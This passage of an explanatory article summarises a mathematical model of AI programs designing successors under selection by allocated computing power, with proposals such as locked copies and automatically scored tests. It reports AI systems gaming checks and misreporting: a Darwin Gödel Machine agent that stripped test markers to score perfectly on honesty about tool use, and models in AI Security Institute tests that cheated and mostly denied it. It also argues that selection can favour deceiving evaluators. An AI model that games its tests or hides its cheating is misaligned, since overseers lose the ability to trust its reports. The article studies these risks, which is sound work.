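Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, published a mathematical model of this arrangement in April 2026. In his model, each program designs successors, and its code alone determines how likely it is to propose a particular one. People cannot set this probability, but they decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness.

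The possible designs form a tree whose branches keep dividing and never rejoin. A DNA mutation changes little, and a later mutation can reverse it. But an AI system might design a successor almost entirely unlike itself, and later generations would be very unlikely to return to the old design.

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of its long-term success on such a tree. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 512.

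Harris measures long-term success by the lineage exponent. If Z(s) is the total amount descended from one unit of a program after s generations, then:

**lineage exponent = the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows**

This is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. If good and bad periods keep alternating and getting longer, Z(s)^(1/s) may never settle on one value, so Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.

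A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because all of its descendants are also the ancestor's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the next by 0.25, and so on. After one step up and one step down, a program has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the original's, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5. The line that always goes up approaches 2, and every branch that leaves it eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

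### Why fitness can fall, and how locking prevents it

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, even though people reward the programs they prefer. For example, fitness halves with each generation if every program designs exactly one successor that is half as fit as itself. The tree is then a single line, and every program in a generation is the same. People can give the line less computing power, but there is no better line to receive it. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero and the whole change in fitness comes from imperfect copying.

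Harris suggests that a capable program might design a worse successor because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards a better design. The program might also make a mistake.

His remedy is a condition called locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original program and produces only copies of itself. The table applies this condition to the single line above, with η = 10%.

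| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness without locking | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Mean fitness with locking | 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

With locking, mean fitness falls at first because most programs are still new, worse designs. But the locked copies of the first program keep their fitness of 1, and by generation 5 they make up 93% of the population as the others dwindle.

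Harris proves that, with locking, mean fitness always approaches the highest value that any line of designs can reach, provided that this value is finite. Suppose that the highest value is 2 and η is again 10%:

1. Choose a level just below the maximum, such as 1.9. At least one design must exceed it, say with a fitness of 1.95.
2. Locked copies of this design multiply by 1.95 in every generation.
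3. Designs at or below 1.9 multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked designs above 1.9 turn at least 10% of their successors into locked copies, so the remainder grows by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
4. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore outgrow everything else. The same argument works for any level closer to 2.

This can be slow. If one group grows by a factor of 1.95 each generation and another by 1.9, the ratio between them changes by only 2.6% per generation and takes 100 generations to change thirteenfold.

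A developer could do something similar by keeping old versions in competition with new ones, or by returning to an old version when the new one is worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the guarantee depends on old copies keeping their fitness. If the tests become harder or customers expect more, a locked copy will become less fit even though it hasn't changed.

Under a weaker rule, where each program has only a chance η of designing a successor at least as good as itself, mean fitness may rise and fall for ever. Its long-run geometric average will be at least η times the maximum, so when η is 10% the guaranteed minimum is only a tenth of the maximum. Even with locking, very unfit programs can keep reappearing in large numbers if fitness has no upper limit.

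High fitness also doesn't guarantee safety. With locking and a finite maximum, harmful programs of low fitness shrink to a tiny share, but that may still be too many. If one program in a million is dangerous and ten million are running, ten are dangerous. Harris notes that where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even as average fitness approaches its maximum.

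### Deception and objective tests

People may give computing power to a program because it is useful or because it has fooled them. Harris adds the two effects, so fitness = capability + deception. He assumes that a program can have any amount of either, and that its level of one does not affect how well it designs the other into its successors.

If capability can contribute up to 10 points to fitness and deception up to 5, the maximum fitness is 15. With locking, the population's fitness approaches 15, so capability must approach 10 and deception must approach 5. A highly capable but honest program would lose because its fitness could be at most 10.

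The result assumes that capability and deception don't conflict. If a program instead had 10 units of effort to divide between them, and each unit added 1 point to fitness when put into capability and 2 when put into deception, selection would favour pure deception. If evaluators usually caught deceivers and cut off their computing power, deception would reduce fitness and selection would favour honesty. The outcome therefore depends more on how well evaluators detect deception than on fitness being the sum of the two traits.

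Harris proposes allocating computing power to programs based on their automatically scored results on a well-defined task, instead of on human judgment. He accepts that programs might still find ways to game the score, but argues that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people.

This proposal is very well suited to tasks such as mathematical proof, where a computer can check the result. In September 2026, according to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to write a proof that a computer could check. The check would have rejected a wrong proof, however persuasive, but a person still has to confirm that the agents proved the intended statement.

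Most automatic tests are much easier to fool. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested for false claims about using tools, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on. Nobody judged that agent by talking to it, but its score would have misled anyone who trusted it. A system that games a test can also deceive people directly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

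In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, too, deception accompanied cheating on automatic tests, so selection may still affect honesty even when no human does the scoring. Harris's proposal probably weakens one direct pressure towards deception. It would work best where a correct result is easy to check and the test is hard to tamper with. Those conditions exclude much of what people want from AI, such as good advice.

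### Selection, learning and deliberate search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, from November 2026, compares the speed of three ways a population can adjust to a changed world. In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which works in each generation. The first action works with probability p, and individuals who choose the action that doesn't work leave no offspring.

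The best lineage divides its members in the same proportion, with a fraction p choosing the first action. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would do well until the first time the other one worked, and would then die out. If a fraction f chooses the first action instead of p, the lineage's expected logarithmic growth is lower by:

**loss = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))**

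This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. In the main example, p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone still behaves as if it were 0.4 and so loses 0.081 per generation, but one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for 0.6. The table shows how long each kind of change takes to reduce the population's loss to 1% of its starting value.

| Kind of change | What happens in each generation | Generations needed |
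|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted individuals leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also learn, closing 10% of the gap, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try a random improvement that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

The second figure follows from the loss being roughly proportional to the square of the gap near the best behaviour. To cut the loss to a hundredth, the gap has to shrink to a tenth, and 0.9²² is about 0.1. Darwinian change is slow mainly because well-adapted individuals are rare at the start. If there were none at the start, it would never succeed, because the model has no mutation.

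Learning is not always faster than selection. If individuals closed only 1% of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian change would take 223 generations. The speed of agent-directed change also depends heavily on the assumptions that every attempted improvement goes in the right direction and that an outside evaluator always picks the best one. Making ten attempts per generation instead of one reduces the time only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because no attempt can close more than half of the gap.

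The evaluator may reward the wrong target. If it scores 0.5 highest when the best behaviour is 0.6, the agents will approach 0.5 just as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, and their scores will rise throughout. More attempts will bring them to 0.5 sooner without correcting the error.

Natural selection can eventually correct this, because reproduction in this model depends on how well an individual actually performs, not on the evaluator's assessment. But individuals at 0.5 lose only 0.020 per generation compared with those at 0.6, so the rare well-adapted lineage would need roughly 500 generations to reduce the population's loss to 1%. A small error in the target therefore takes longer to correct than a large one.

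Harris's model has no such correction. Fitness is the computing power that people allocate, so if they measure the wrong thing, selection favours the wrong thing for as long as they keep doing so. AI companies today are between the two models, because they allocate computing power by their own tests but may lose customers if a product fails in use.

### What both models leave out

Both models are simple enough to solve, and they achieve this by leaving out much of what happens in AI development:

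- AI systems that communicate, cooperate or respond to one another's strategies
- merged models, and designs or data borrowed from another lineage
- developers who change their tests after seeing the results
- measurements of real AI systems, which would be needed to turn generations and probabilities into forecasts

The comparison of three kinds of change also keeps the speed of learning, the reach of each attempt and the evaluator fixed across generations, so it omits the possibility that systems become better at improving themselves. Harris allows for this, because a successor may be a better designer than the program that made it, but his programs can't adjust their designs to what other programs or people are doing.

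The missing developers could change the results in either direction. They might notice and repair a flawed test long before natural selection would have corrected the error, but their repairs could also create new ways to pass, as Ofria's did in Avida.
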